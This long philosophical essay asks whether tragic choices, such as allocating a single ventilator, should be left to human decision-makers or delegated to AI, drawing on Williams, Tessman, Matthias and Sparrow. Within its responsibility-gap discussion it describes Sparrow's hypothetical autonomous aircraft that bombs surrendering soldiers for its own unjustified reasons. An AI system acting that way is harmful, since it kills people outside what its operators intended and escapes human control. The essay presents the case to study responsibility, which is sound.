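# Whether tragic choices should be reserved for human decision-makers rather than delegated to AI

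## What a tragic choice is and what delegating one would mean

A tragic choice is one in which serious moral claims conflict and every available option leaves one of them unmet. For example, a hospital may have one free ventilator and two patients in respiratory failure, and the patient who goes without it will die. Many physicians faced such choices in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt made the phrase familiar with their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, about how societies ration scarce goods. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2022) applied it to decisions that people might hand over to machines.

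The hospital could organise the decision in several ways. An *unaided physician* could examine both patients and decide. An *advised physician* could decide with the help of a survival score, a number that software computes from each patient's records to estimate their chance of survival. Under *automatic allocation*, the ventilator would go to the patient with the higher score, and nobody would review the result.

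Reservation is the claim that a human must make a certain kind of choice, however well a machine could make it. If the score predicts survival badly, the hospital has an ordinary reason not to rely on it, whether or not the choice is tragic. The harder case is one in which the score is at least as good as the physician's judgement, more patients survive under automatic allocation, and someone still thinks a human ought to decide.

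Delegation means letting another person, a rule, a lottery or a machine settle the choice. It is much older than software. A physician delegates when she refers the decision to a triage committee or tosses a coin. It is harder to say whether a physician who receives a score as advice has delegated. The decision is hers if she has an hour and the full notes, but she is a symbolic decider if she has ninety seconds and a manager who expects her to follow the score. A symbolic decider is a human who formally makes the decision but lacks the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise.

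### Conflicts and dilemmas

Many moral conflicts have an obvious answer. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since lost his mind. Returning what one has borrowed is a real duty, but protecting people from harm overrides it. In a genuine dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it, a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Commonly proposed examples include Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with a mother who had no other consolation, and the heroine of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a camp guard orders to pick which of her two children will die. Sophie's case is harder to resolve by ranking moral rules, because both demands come from the same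 rule, that she should protect her child. The ventilator case is similar, since the physician has the same duty to each patient.

Ignorance can be mistaken for a dilemma. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that a person who does not know, and perhaps cannot know, what is right is not yet in a genuine dilemma, because there may be a right answer that she is unable to find. Suppose the physician cannot tell which patient is likelier to survive, and likelihood of survival is what ought to count. A good survival score from a machine would then end her difficulty. But if the two patients have equal claims, or claims that nobody can compare, a more accurate prediction does not help her choose. Real cases usually involve both ignorance and genuine dilemma, and a hospital that buys a better score may have trouble saying how much of the problem the score has solved.

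A tragic choice need not be a dilemma in the strict sense. Suppose one patient has a 70 per cent chance of survival with the ventilator, the other has a 40 per cent chance, and everyone agrees that the first should have it. The choice is still tragic because the second patient's serious claim goes unmet.

### Moral remainder and agent-regret

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, explained what persists after such a choice by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. A man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. He must give up at least one of his beliefs, and once he decides that it is false, he no longer holds it. Any regret he feels comes from having wanted it to be true. Desires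 are different because they can persist after a person decides against them. In Danaher's illustration, somebody who would like both a summer holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York takes the holiday, and may still regret missing New York even if the holiday is a good one.

Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. Someone who has acted for the best can still regret what she did not do, and may try to make it up to the person whose claim she passed over. He wrote that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". Moral remainder is what a person still owes, or fittingly regrets, after taking the best available option. His extreme example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who kills his daughter so that the expedition to Troy can go ahead. Williams writes that Agamemnon "lies awake, not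 because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", and allows that he might even be convinced, on reasonable grounds, that he did the better thing.

Williams uses promises to answer the objection that regret after acting for the best is either irrational or only natural distress at an unpleasant task, with no moral content. He argues that a man who breaks a promise for good reason may still regret breaking it, and that this regret can only come from a moral thought, because nothing else about a broken promise is distressing. That seems right but incomplete. Allyn Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams hasn't explained why anybody should feel regret over a reason that other reasons have defeated. Regret also doesn't imply wrongdoing. The *Moral Dilemmas* entry borrows the example of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic.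 She will regret the pain intensely, but she has done nothing wrong. So the fact that the physician at the ventilator feels terrible, and ought to, shows that making the best choice may not settle the matter for her, but not that she was in a dilemma.

Agent-regret is Williams's name for the regret a person feels at having caused a harm, even without fault. In an example from his essay "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reproduces, a lorry driver runs over a child despite driving carefully. He will feel differently from any onlooker, including a passenger beside him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would have some doubt about a driver who accepted the consolation too easily. He may look for a way to make amends, although he was not to blame.

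Unlike the driver, the physician knows beforehand that somebody will die. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Jake Wojtowicz distinguishes accidents from choices in which the person can see in advance that every option is lamentable. He largely sets these choices aside as more complicated, though he expects his analysis to extend to them. He argues that people can regret having done something without regretting that it happened. His example is a firing squad in which one rifle is loaded with a blank. No rifleman knows who has the blank, so each can tell himself that he did not fire a fatal shot. This precaution makes sense only if the men might regret their own part in the killing, whatever they think of the execution. Automatic allocation of ventilators could plausibly spare hospital staff a similar regret, because a patient would still die without one, but nobody at the bedside would have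 chosen which patient.

### Two arguments that there are no dilemmas

Some philosophers hold that genuine dilemmas are impossible. One argument for this relies on the principle, usually traced to Kant, that "ought implies can". Applied to patients A and B, the argument runs as follows.

1. The physician ought to ventilate A, and she ought to ventilate B.
2. She cannot ventilate both.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both (the principle of agglomeration).
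4. If she ought to do something, she can do it ("ought implies can").
5. From 1 and 3, she ought to ventilate both; so, by 4, she can ventilate both, which contradicts 2.

Anyone who accepts both agglomeration and "ought implies can" must conclude that at most one of the two duties was real. Williams preferred to give up agglomeration. On his view, the physician thinks that she ought to do each thing, not that she ought to do both, and she can do either one alone. Similarly, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams admitted that such parallels do not disprove agglomeration for "ought". The American philosopher Lisa Tessman, in *Rocks and Hard Places*, instead rejects "ought implies can" and holds that morality sometimes requires the impossible.

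The *Moral Dilemmas* entry gives a related argument that uses neither principle and that neither reply answers. Ventilating B means not ventilating A. If a person is obliged to do whatever her obligatory acts necessarily involve, the physician is obliged not to ventilate A, whom she is also obliged to ventilate. Almost no logician of obligation accepts that the same act can be both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas commonly answer that an obligation to perform an act does not extend to everything the act involves. They need an independent reason for this claim, because otherwise both sides are relying only on intuition.

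Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist also say that the physician's duty is to ventilate one patient or the other. If a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, few people would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. This account fits the ventilator case rather well, but it fits less well when every option is something a person must normally never do.

The other denial is consequentialist. It accepts that duties conflict but holds that working out the consequences will nearly always show one option to be best. Danaher describes a physician with two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. She might compare the quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how good they are to live) that each treatment would gain, and conclude that her obligation is to the patient with the higher total. On this view, the choice seemed tragic only because she had not yet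 done the calculation, and a machine that calculates well is an obvious candidate to make such choices.

Tessman's reply begins with the story of a physician she calls Dr Santana, adapted from events during Hurricane Katrina. A flooded hospital must evacuate by nightfall, and some patients cannot leave. Dr Santana can kill them without their consent or abandon them to a slow and terrifying death. She judges that a lethal dose is better, and she may well be correct. Tessman holds that she has still done something wrong, though nobody can blame her for it, because every alternative was worse. She reasons that there are many kinds of values, such as fairness, loyalty, freedom and well-being, and that a gain in one does not always make up for a loss in another. Measuring them on a common scale would remove the conflict only by treating them as a single value. Tessman argued in *The Questions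 of Plural and Conflicting Demands* (2016) that there may therefore be a best possible thing to do but no right one.

In setting out Tessman's position, Danaher also appeals to the uniqueness of persons, citing Linda Zagzebski. This idea helps explain why choosing between two patients whose lives are both at stake is tragic, which plural values do not obviously do. If each person is irreplaceable and equally valuable, then saving A does not fulfill the physician's obligation to B, and saving more life years in total does not compensate B.

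These replies are more persuasive about loss than about wrongdoing. One can agree that B was irreplaceable and that no total makes up for B's death, and still think the physician did nothing wrong. Tessman gets from the loss to a wrong by trusting the sense of failure that people report in such situations. Her opponents can instead explain that feeling as an automatic reaction to acting against a norm, whether or not the act was justified, and the dispute remains open.

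Deciding who should make tragic choices does not require first settling whether dilemmas are real. Danaher argues that it may be enough if dilemmas seem real to the people who face them, or if those people are uncertain, because the strain of choosing will be much the same. This argument covers only the psychological side, since a person can be distressed by a debt she doesn't owe. But people who deny that dilemmas are real can also accept that the right choice may leave a modest moral remainder. W. D. Ross, the Oxford moral philosopher, thought that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the promisee. If that holds for a minor promise, it is hard to see why B's family should not be owed at least an explanation. Only arguments that start from the absence of any right answer need dilemmas to be real.

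### Cases, rules and reasons

Deciding that patient A gets the ventilator is a case decision, while deciding that ventilators go to whoever is most likely to survive, or to whoever arrived first, is a rule decision that settles every later case of the same kind. Automatic allocation removes people only from the case decision. Someone still chose to predict survival rather than years of life gained, and decided what happens when two patients have equal scores. If the software learned to score patients from past records, the rule can be hard to find, because no one may have written down how much each year of age should count.

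"Humans should decide" is therefore ambiguous. One person might accept automatic allocation as long as an elected or professional body had debated and adopted the rule. Another would object that no human had considered these two patients.

The two levels are partly connected. Tessman describes a choice between conflicting requirements as a contribution to a shared morality, because the person who puts one requirement before another is in effect proposing that her community rank them the same way. A physician's decisions in individual cases can therefore become a rule without anyone having adopted it. Tessman also remarks that people tend to want public officials to allocate resources by impartial reasoning, but want those who love them to respond without needing to reason at all. That would favour rules for allocating ventilators, though she gives no survey evidence for the remark.

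Adopting a rule does not remove the conflict. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that a person who meets a moral conflict should revise the principles that produced it, and would then be prepared if the situation recurred. Williams found it implausible that she could face the recurrence without a qualm. On Hare's view, she could regret only having been unprepared, not what she had left undone. Similarly, a hospital's allocation rule may spare the staff an agonising deliberation, but the patient who goes without has as strong a claim as before.

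Two further terms concern what happens after the decision. Answerability is being the person who can properly be asked to give reasons for it. Accountability is being open to blame, sanction or a duty to make amends for it. Everyday talk runs them together, partly because "holding responsible", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, typically arises where people are blaming someone. Yet either can occur without the other. Suppose that B dies and B's daughter asks why. The unaided physician can tell her what she saw and how she weighed it, and if she decided with care the daughter has an answer and nobody to blame. Now suppose that the hospital pays the family a settlement after an automatic allocation that none of its staff can explain. The family has received amends and no answer. (Usage varies. In a classification that Danaher takes from a European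 Commission report on autonomous vehicles, an "accountability gap" means that no one can give a public account of a harm, which is a lack of answerability in the present sense.)

### Three positions

Strict reservation is the view that a human must make tragic choices even where a machine would make them better by every measure of outcome. It rules out automatic allocation whatever the survival figures, and it allows a physician to be advised by a score only if she is really free to depart from it. If the score is better than the physician's judgment, some patients will die under strict reservation who would otherwise have lived. A defender therefore needs a reason that does not depend on machine error, and must also say whether the reservation covers case decisions, rule decisions or both.

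A weaker view is that humans should presumptively make tragic choices, but that other considerations can outweigh this presumption. Anyone who wants automatic allocation has to justify it, which they could do by showing a large gain in survival, or serious harm to the staff who would otherwise have to choose. Most people's first reaction is probably close to this view. But it gives little guidance until someone specifies how large the gain must be, and a presumption that any small improvement could defeat would be of little use.

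On the view that tragic choices should not be reserved for humans, it doesn't matter in itself whether a human or a machine decides. The hospital should pick whichever arrangement does best by the standards that apply to any allocation, such as lives saved, fairness and the chance to correct mistakes. It could still leave the decision to physicians where they do better. A good that only a human decider can supply would count against this view if it were worth having even if it means saving fewer lives.

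## The argument that someone must be able to answer for the choice

Philosophers have discussed responsibility more than any other good at stake here. If a physician made the choice, patient B's family knows whom to question and, if she was careless, whom to blame. If the allocation was automatic, there may be nobody to question or blame. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a harm for which no one is fully responsible, though a human who did the same would have been. Someone who worries about such gaps can favour reserving the choice for humans without claiming that machines make more mistakes than people.

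### Control, knowledge and learning machines

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the familiar view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning she could freely choose between different courses of action. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so the operator can control it and is responsible for the results as long as it works as described. Otherwise the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

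Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. An artificial neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, and it contains no list of rules that anyone could inspect. Some machines also keep learning in use by trial and error, and must make mistakes to improve. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without a senior pathologist who could check every result. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. When it wrongly tells a healthy patient that she has cancer, the programmers have done the best they could. Matthias concluded that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does.

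The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. A hospital can freeze its survival score, test it on past patients and measure how often it is wrong, though it may still not know why B received a particular number. Matthias did not think that knowing the error rate was enough, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their optimum, that does not rule out errors or settle who is responsible for them.

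### Sparrow's argument about war

Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to change its moral and legal practice. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew the opposite conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners, that does not justify killing them. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

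1. An army fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
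5. So an army that uses such weapons does not fight justly.

Most replies attack the third step. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, since she took that risk. He thinks autonomous weapons are different because an officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. He compares them to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are too young to bear responsibility for what they do. Holding no one responsible would be unjust to the dead. An army could decide to blame the officer anyway, but it would then sometimes punish officers unjustly for things they could not control.

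Sparrow also doubts that requiring human approval of each strike would solve the problem for long, because combat is becoming too fast for people to review each decision. A fighter pilot who relies on a computer to sort friend from foe already depends on the machine's decision. The advised physician is in much the same position if she cannot independently check the score.

He gives two reasons for the first step. One is practical, because war crimes trials need defendants. The other is respect for the people killed. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their "grieving relatives are entitled to an answer as to why they died". That answer includes who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Most of the paper is about blame and punishment, but this remark is about answerability, and it applies to hospitals far better than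 the rest of the paper does.

Johannes Himmelreich later proposed a general definition, which Michael Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes in a survey of the debate. There is a gap if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human person who did the same thing would be responsible for it.

A merely minimal agent can decide and act on its own but cannot respond to moral reasons. The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible. It may also exclude survival scores. A score only produces a number, so it seems natural to describe it as a tool the hospital uses to allocate ventilators, like a printed table of points. On that description, the hospital acted, and the search for a responsible person starts with the hospital.

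### Replies to the argument

Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if everyone involved had a justification or an excuse, the harm was an accident and blame isn't called for. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, like a drunk man who had no control at the time of the harm but could have stayed sober. A hospital manager who installs a score without testing it would be indirectly to blame for later deaths. They think the real problem is that machines can causally control important outcomes without the moral control that a person would bring. Because this puts others at risk, they think people have a duty to correct it.

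In *The Soldier's Share*, the philosopher Kevin Schieman reaches a similar conclusion about war, where soldiers and commanders already share responsibility. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a girl and killed her family. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. He was plainly to blame, and Schieman argues that the leaders who kept him on duty were too. A commander who deploys a weapon she has reason to distrust is in a comparable position. The comparison is less useful for judging a commander who had every reason to trust the weapon.

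According to Da Silva, Daniel Tigard replies that people see a gap because they think of responsibility only as accountability. When nobody is to blame, other practices, such as giving reasons, may supply what seemed to be missing. This explains some cases well, but Da Silva points out that an explanation does not obviously help people who need redress. For example, a family that lost its income when it lost B needs money as well as an explanation.

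Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. When a driverless lorry kills a pedestrian, engineers wrote its software, testers looked for failures, officials checked it against the standards, designers chose which alerts the user would see, and the user relied on it. Kiener argues that people like these can be answerable for the death without being at fault, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

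In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some killings by robots would leave nobody to blame, but deny that this makes the robots impermissible. They compare the robots to bridges. If a bridge collapses in conditions its engineers should have planned for, someone is responsible. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are tragic but nobody's fault, because the resources needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think the question is whether the builders may impose the remaining risk on other people.

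Simpson and Müller judge a risk by whether it can be justified to each person who bears it. They borrow an example in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. A second leaves 11, but it raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, and those people can reasonably object. A third removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, which leaves 10. Simpson and Müller find this policy acceptable if no more equal policy would do as well. They think killer robots could be similar, because one side's soldiers would be out of danger and civilians on the other side would be safer than if they faced human soldiers. Armies could then use the robots, provided they also made the risk to civilians as low as the technology allows.

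This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a gap is intolerable in itself, but it is also demanding when applied to ventilators. A survival score might save more patients overall while giving some groups, such as people with kidney disease, a worse chance than bedside physicians would have given them. That looks like the second policy. To pass the test, a hospital would have to compare each group's prospects under the two arrangements, and a higher overall survival rate would not be enough.

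Recent work has not settled the dispute. Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, approaches it through collective and institutional responsibility. He argues for prohibiting weapons that no human operates or supervises, but allows that some supervised weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions. In his view, sharing responsibility among many people does not remove the need for a human to supervise the machine.

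Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about what responsibility is. On one view, facts about a person's control and knowledge determine whether she is responsible, and reactions such as resentment at best track those facts. On the other, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", the reactions are more basic, and to be responsible is to be someone towards whom they are fitting. Sparrow holds the first view and finds a responsibility gap, though others who hold it find none. Some who hold the second view also deny that there is a gap, and Oimann and Tollon found nobody who holds that view and believes in one.

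Practices of holding people responsible can change. If hospitals and the public came to treat the medical director as the person responsible for automatic allocations, then on the practice-based view she might be responsible. On the view that responsibility doesn't depend on such practices, the hospital would only have given her a job title. Critics of the practice-based view object that small children would not become responsible if most people started blaming them, so its defenders require reactions such as blame to be fitting. The disagreement matters a great deal for whether the director can be blamed, but less for whether she can give reasons, since if she approved the rule she can explain why, whichever theory is correct.

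### When nobody did wrong

The central examples in this debate are errors and crimes, such as a false diagnosis or the killing of surrendering soldiers. But a tragic choice can go as well as possible and still leave B dead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a gap as a case in which a machine does something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed. If A had the better chance of survival, and survival is what should count, blame for choosing A is not fitting, so there is no gap. There is also no gap under Himmelreich's third condition if "responsible" means open to blame, because a careful physician who chose A would not have been to blame either. No one is to blame even for the unavoidable wrongs that Tessman describes.

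The argument about blame is a weak defense of strict reservation, because there is no blame to allocate when the machine decides well.

The argument is stronger if "responsible" means answerable, a reading that Da Silva thinks Himmelreich's conditions allow. The careful physician would have been answerable for her choice, so if nobody is answerable for the same choice under automatic allocation, that answerability has been lost.

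Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why someone should have to answer for a choice that was not wrong. Gardner held that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone justifiably fails to act on it. A parent who had good grounds for not taking the children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener applies the idea to Williams's blameless lorry driver. The driver would disrespect the dead child's parents if he told them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He should acknowledge his part in it, explain what care he took, and assure them that he takes their child's rights seriously. His answer may be as short as saying that he did his best and failed.

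Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not she was at fault. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver should do next, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, whom he discusses, holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

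The physician's case is easier than the driver's. Her choice reflects her judgement, so Shoemaker's reason for excusing the driver does not apply to her. It may be less clear that she caused the harm in Kiener's sense, because the disease killed B. But she had a strong reason to ventilate B and justifiably did not act on it, which is the situation Gardner describes. On this account, giving B's family an answer is part of the moral remainder of the choice.

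Answering for a choice has a narrower purpose than blame. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2024), who doubts that responsibility gaps threaten anything worth keeping, lists what philosophers have thought blame is for. It may deter wrongdoing, make people more sensitive to moral reasons, bring wrongdoers to feel remorse, or register a protest. These purposes hardly apply when nobody did wrong. She also lists bringing disagreements about moral norms into the open and helping people revise those norms. That could still happen in a hospital, because B's family may notice a problem with the allocation rule that the people who wrote it missed.

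### What B's daughter could ask

Suppose the hospital allocates the ventilator automatically, A receives it, and B's daughter asks for an explanation. Whether answering her requires a human to have decided this particular case depends on what she wants to know.

A patient's daughter may ask why the hospital ranks patients by their chance of survival. The people who chose that rule can answer her, probably better than a physician who chose under pressure and had never compared the alternatives. She may also ask whether the hospital had the right facts about her mother. A clinician who did not make the decision can still check the records with her afterwards, though by then it is too late to correct a mistake.

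It is harder to explain to the daughter why her mother's score was 40 per cent. If the score comes from a short table of points, anyone can go through the addition with her. If a neural network produced it, the hospital may be able to say only that 40 per cent of patients with similar records survived. Matthias was right that a success rate does not show who is responsible for a failure, but when the rule is to treat whoever is more likely to survive, a well-tested survival rate is the actual reason for the choice. The daughter can still ask whether the figure is reliable for people like her mother, and how much her mother's age or disability counted. A hospital that cannot tell her does not fully know what rule it has adopted. That is a good reason to prefer a score that people can read, perhaps even if it is somewhat less accurate, but it is not yet a reason to have a physician decide.

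Finally, she may ask whether anyone thought about her mother in particular. Nobody did. The hospital can give reasons for this too, because physicians who make exceptions may make them for patients they like or for families who complain loudly. The daughter may even agree. But if she wanted somebody to have considered her mother before the decision, explaining why nobody did doesn't meet that wish, which only a human deciding the case could have met.

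It is less clear that she has a right to it. Sparrow's claim about respect seems to support her, since he thinks someone should accept responsibility for each decision to take a life. But in his later *Robots and respect* (2016), he allows that if an autonomous weapon is only the means by which its commanders kill, what respect for the enemy requires is essentially a matter of convention. The same could be true of hospital allocation. If most people regard automatic allocation as an insult to the patient, a hospital has a reason to avoid it. But the daughter may have no such complaint if people have openly debated it and see it as fair.

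A human decision-maker can also explain less in the cases where reserving the choice for humans seems most natural. If A and B had equal chances, or claims that nobody can compare, the physician can explain why each claim was serious but not why she chose A over B, because no reason favoured A. She can explain that choice no better than a committee whose rule settled the tie.

Putting a human into every case also does not help if her role is only symbolic. A physician who had ninety seconds to approve the allocation can truthfully tell the daughter that A's score was higher, but the daughter already knew that. If answerability does require a human to decide each case, the physician must be able to form her own reasons.

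Having people answer for the rule is complicated by the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes. The supplier, the data team, the ethics committee and the hospital's managers could each truthfully tell the daughter that others were involved, and she might never find anyone willing to speak for the decision. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous robots do. A hospital could name such a person before it switches the system on.

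Sparrow would object that this punishes people for what they could not control. That objection is strong against a prison sentence, but much weaker against a duty to meet the family, explain the reasons for the rule and acknowledge the death. The person appointed must also be able to change or suspend the rule. If she can only apologise, her appointment may become agency laundering, because it would shield the people who can change it.

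### Reasons that a machine gives

The hospital might instead use its software to explain the choice in a letter that lists what counted for and against B and answers the daughter's further questions. Kiener's account separates answering for something from explaining it. An eyewitness can describe an accident without answering for it, and the lorry driver can answer for the accident without explaining its causes in detail. The software's letter would have to both inform the daughter and acknowledge what happened to her mother.

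The letter could inform her well if its stated reasons match what produced the score. But nobody can read the reasons for a score from a neural network's weights, so a fluent letter might be wrong about them. Matthias observed that people are similarly opaque, since nobody can look inside another person's head, and a physician may also give reasons she made up afterwards. One advantage of the machine is that the hospital can test the letter's claims. If the letter says that age made no difference, someone can change B's age in the record and run the score again.

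Acknowledgement is more difficult. The driver's apology means something because he had a duty to the child and recognises that he owes the parents a response. A survival score has no duties. Simpson and Müller suggest that programmers set the goals of less autonomous systems, and the systems cannot revise them. If the daughter objected that the decision should have taken into account her mother's disabled son, who needed her care, the software might produce a thoughtful reply. But unlike someone at the hospital, it could not decide that the daughter was right and treat the next patient differently.

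This leaves open whether a machine could ever answer for a choice. Sparrow's requirement that a responsible machine be able to suffer is about punishment, and it isn't obvious that giving reasons also requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could understand the daughter's objection, accept it and change its own policy would be more than a minimal agent, so there would be no gap under Himmelreich's definition. In the case of a survival score, the letter is better treated as the hospital's own statement, which a member of staff should check before it goes out and be prepared to defend or withdraw.

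## The argument that a human should bear the weight of the choice

Suppose a medical director at the hospital has now explained the rule, the records and the score to B's daughter, and has answered for all three. The daughter might still object that her mother died and nobody was troubled by the decision. Further explanation would not help, because she thinks that when a choice leads to someone's death, somebody ought to feel the weight of having made it.

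The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known version of this idea in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). He imagines a politician who wins office during a colonial war by promising peace. The army has captured a rebel who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it anyway to save the people inside. Walzer holds that the leader may have done the right thing and is still guilty of a moral wrong. He ought to feel guilty, and his guilt shows other people that he is a good man. In a milder example, a candidate can win only by promising building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. Walzer says that the candidate's supporters want this particular man to make the deal because he has scruples about it.

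Walzer's remark about the candidate suggests an argument against handing tragic choices to something without scruples, though he was not thinking of machines.

1. A tragic choice leaves a moral remainder, even when the chooser takes the best option.
2. Someone ought to carry that remainder, which means regretting the loss, apologising for it and making whatever amends are possible.
3. Only a being that can feel regret, apologise and make amends can carry it.
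4. Whoever carries the remainder must be whoever made the choice.
5. So only a being that can feel regret, apologise and make amends should make tragic choices. At present that means a human.

The first premise can be true even if the chooser did nothing wrong. The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, defends something close to the second and third premises in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). He calls the remainder "moral residue", a term from clinical ethics. It builds up over time, even in conscientious clinicians, in what he calls a "crescendo effect". Schiavi thinks ethics includes "owning what remains afterwards". An AI agent can give reasons for what it did and simulate regret, but in his view it cannot bear a sanction, repair the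 damage, apologise or ask for forgiveness.

Some items on this list are harder for a machine than others. Software could send B's family a payment within the hour, but both the money and the debt would be the hospital's, so the hospital would be making amends. It is harder to say whether a machine could respond to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that armies will need robots that can interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately, because the robots will sometimes make mistakes. Such a robot would behave differently next time, which is one of the effects regret has on people.

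Vallor and Vierkant (2024) deny in *Find the Gap* that this is enough. They think that the point of holding people responsible is to develop agents who understand moral reasons, and that better behaviour alone does not show such understanding. A machine's conduct improves because its designers, users and regulators understood what was wrong with it. This seems right about survival scores. The third premise might fail for some future machine that really cared about what it had done, but no hospital is choosing between a physician and such a machine.

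### Whether the person who carries it must have made the choice

The philosopher Trystan Goetze provides the best reason to doubt the fourth premise. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Although the parents did not do it, people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls their relation to the act moral entanglement, which occurs when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Entanglement comes in degrees. A parent may have an obligation to respond, while a citizen whose state has done something terrible may have only some reason to.

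Goetze argues that people who build and deploy autonomous systems are entangled with what those systems do. Engineers chose the training data and decided when training was complete, and others decided where to use the system. If an autonomous drone wrongly kills a child, these people may not be to blame, but they owe the family an apology, an explanation and, where possible, compensation. They should also change the system, or perhaps stop working on such weapons.

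The hospital's medical director is more deeply involved than the parents at the dinner, who never wanted the gravy poured. She adopted automatic allocation knowing that it would leave patients like B without a ventilator. She can regret B's death, apologise to the daughter and press the hospital to help the family. Similarly, the leader in Walzer's own example never touches the prisoner, but he still has dirty hands because other people carry out the torture on his orders.

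Even Schiavi does not insist that a human make each choice. He proposes a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises what an AI agent may do, can pause or disable it, remains answerable when it acts, and carries the moral remainder.

Vallor and Vierkant compare two diagnostic errors, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first case, a clinician made the diagnosis herself. Even in hindsight she cannot say why she missed the disease, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it, and she may lose her reputation, her confidence or her job. In the second case, the patient uploaded test results and an automated system returned the diagnosis. The team behind the system includes engineers, data scientists and a medical professional who checks samples of its output. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them, if any, should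 face the patient's anger. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, because the patient is vulnerable to what the system does but nobody on the team is vulnerable to the patient in return.

Vallor and Vierkant then change the second case so that a single medic invented, built and deployed the system. She may not know why it erred, but she is clearly the person who must answer to the patient. No human made the diagnosis in this version either, so the fourth premise is false as stated. This doesn't refute the more modest claim that hospitals that automate such decisions will tend to have nobody who must answer to the families. Vallor and Vierkant note that corporations and bureaucracies already have this problem, and they expect the remedies to be similar.

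Putting a human into each case does not guarantee an improvement either. Vallor and Vierkant give another example, of an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Automated systems have rebooked the passenger and rerouted the luggage, and the agent can only read out what is on the screen. She is "no more than an organic display screen". The passenger's anger reaches her but can't change anything, and Vallor and Vierkant think she suffers a moral injury too, because she is called on to give something she has no power to give. A physician who makes the decision only symbolically is in much the same position.

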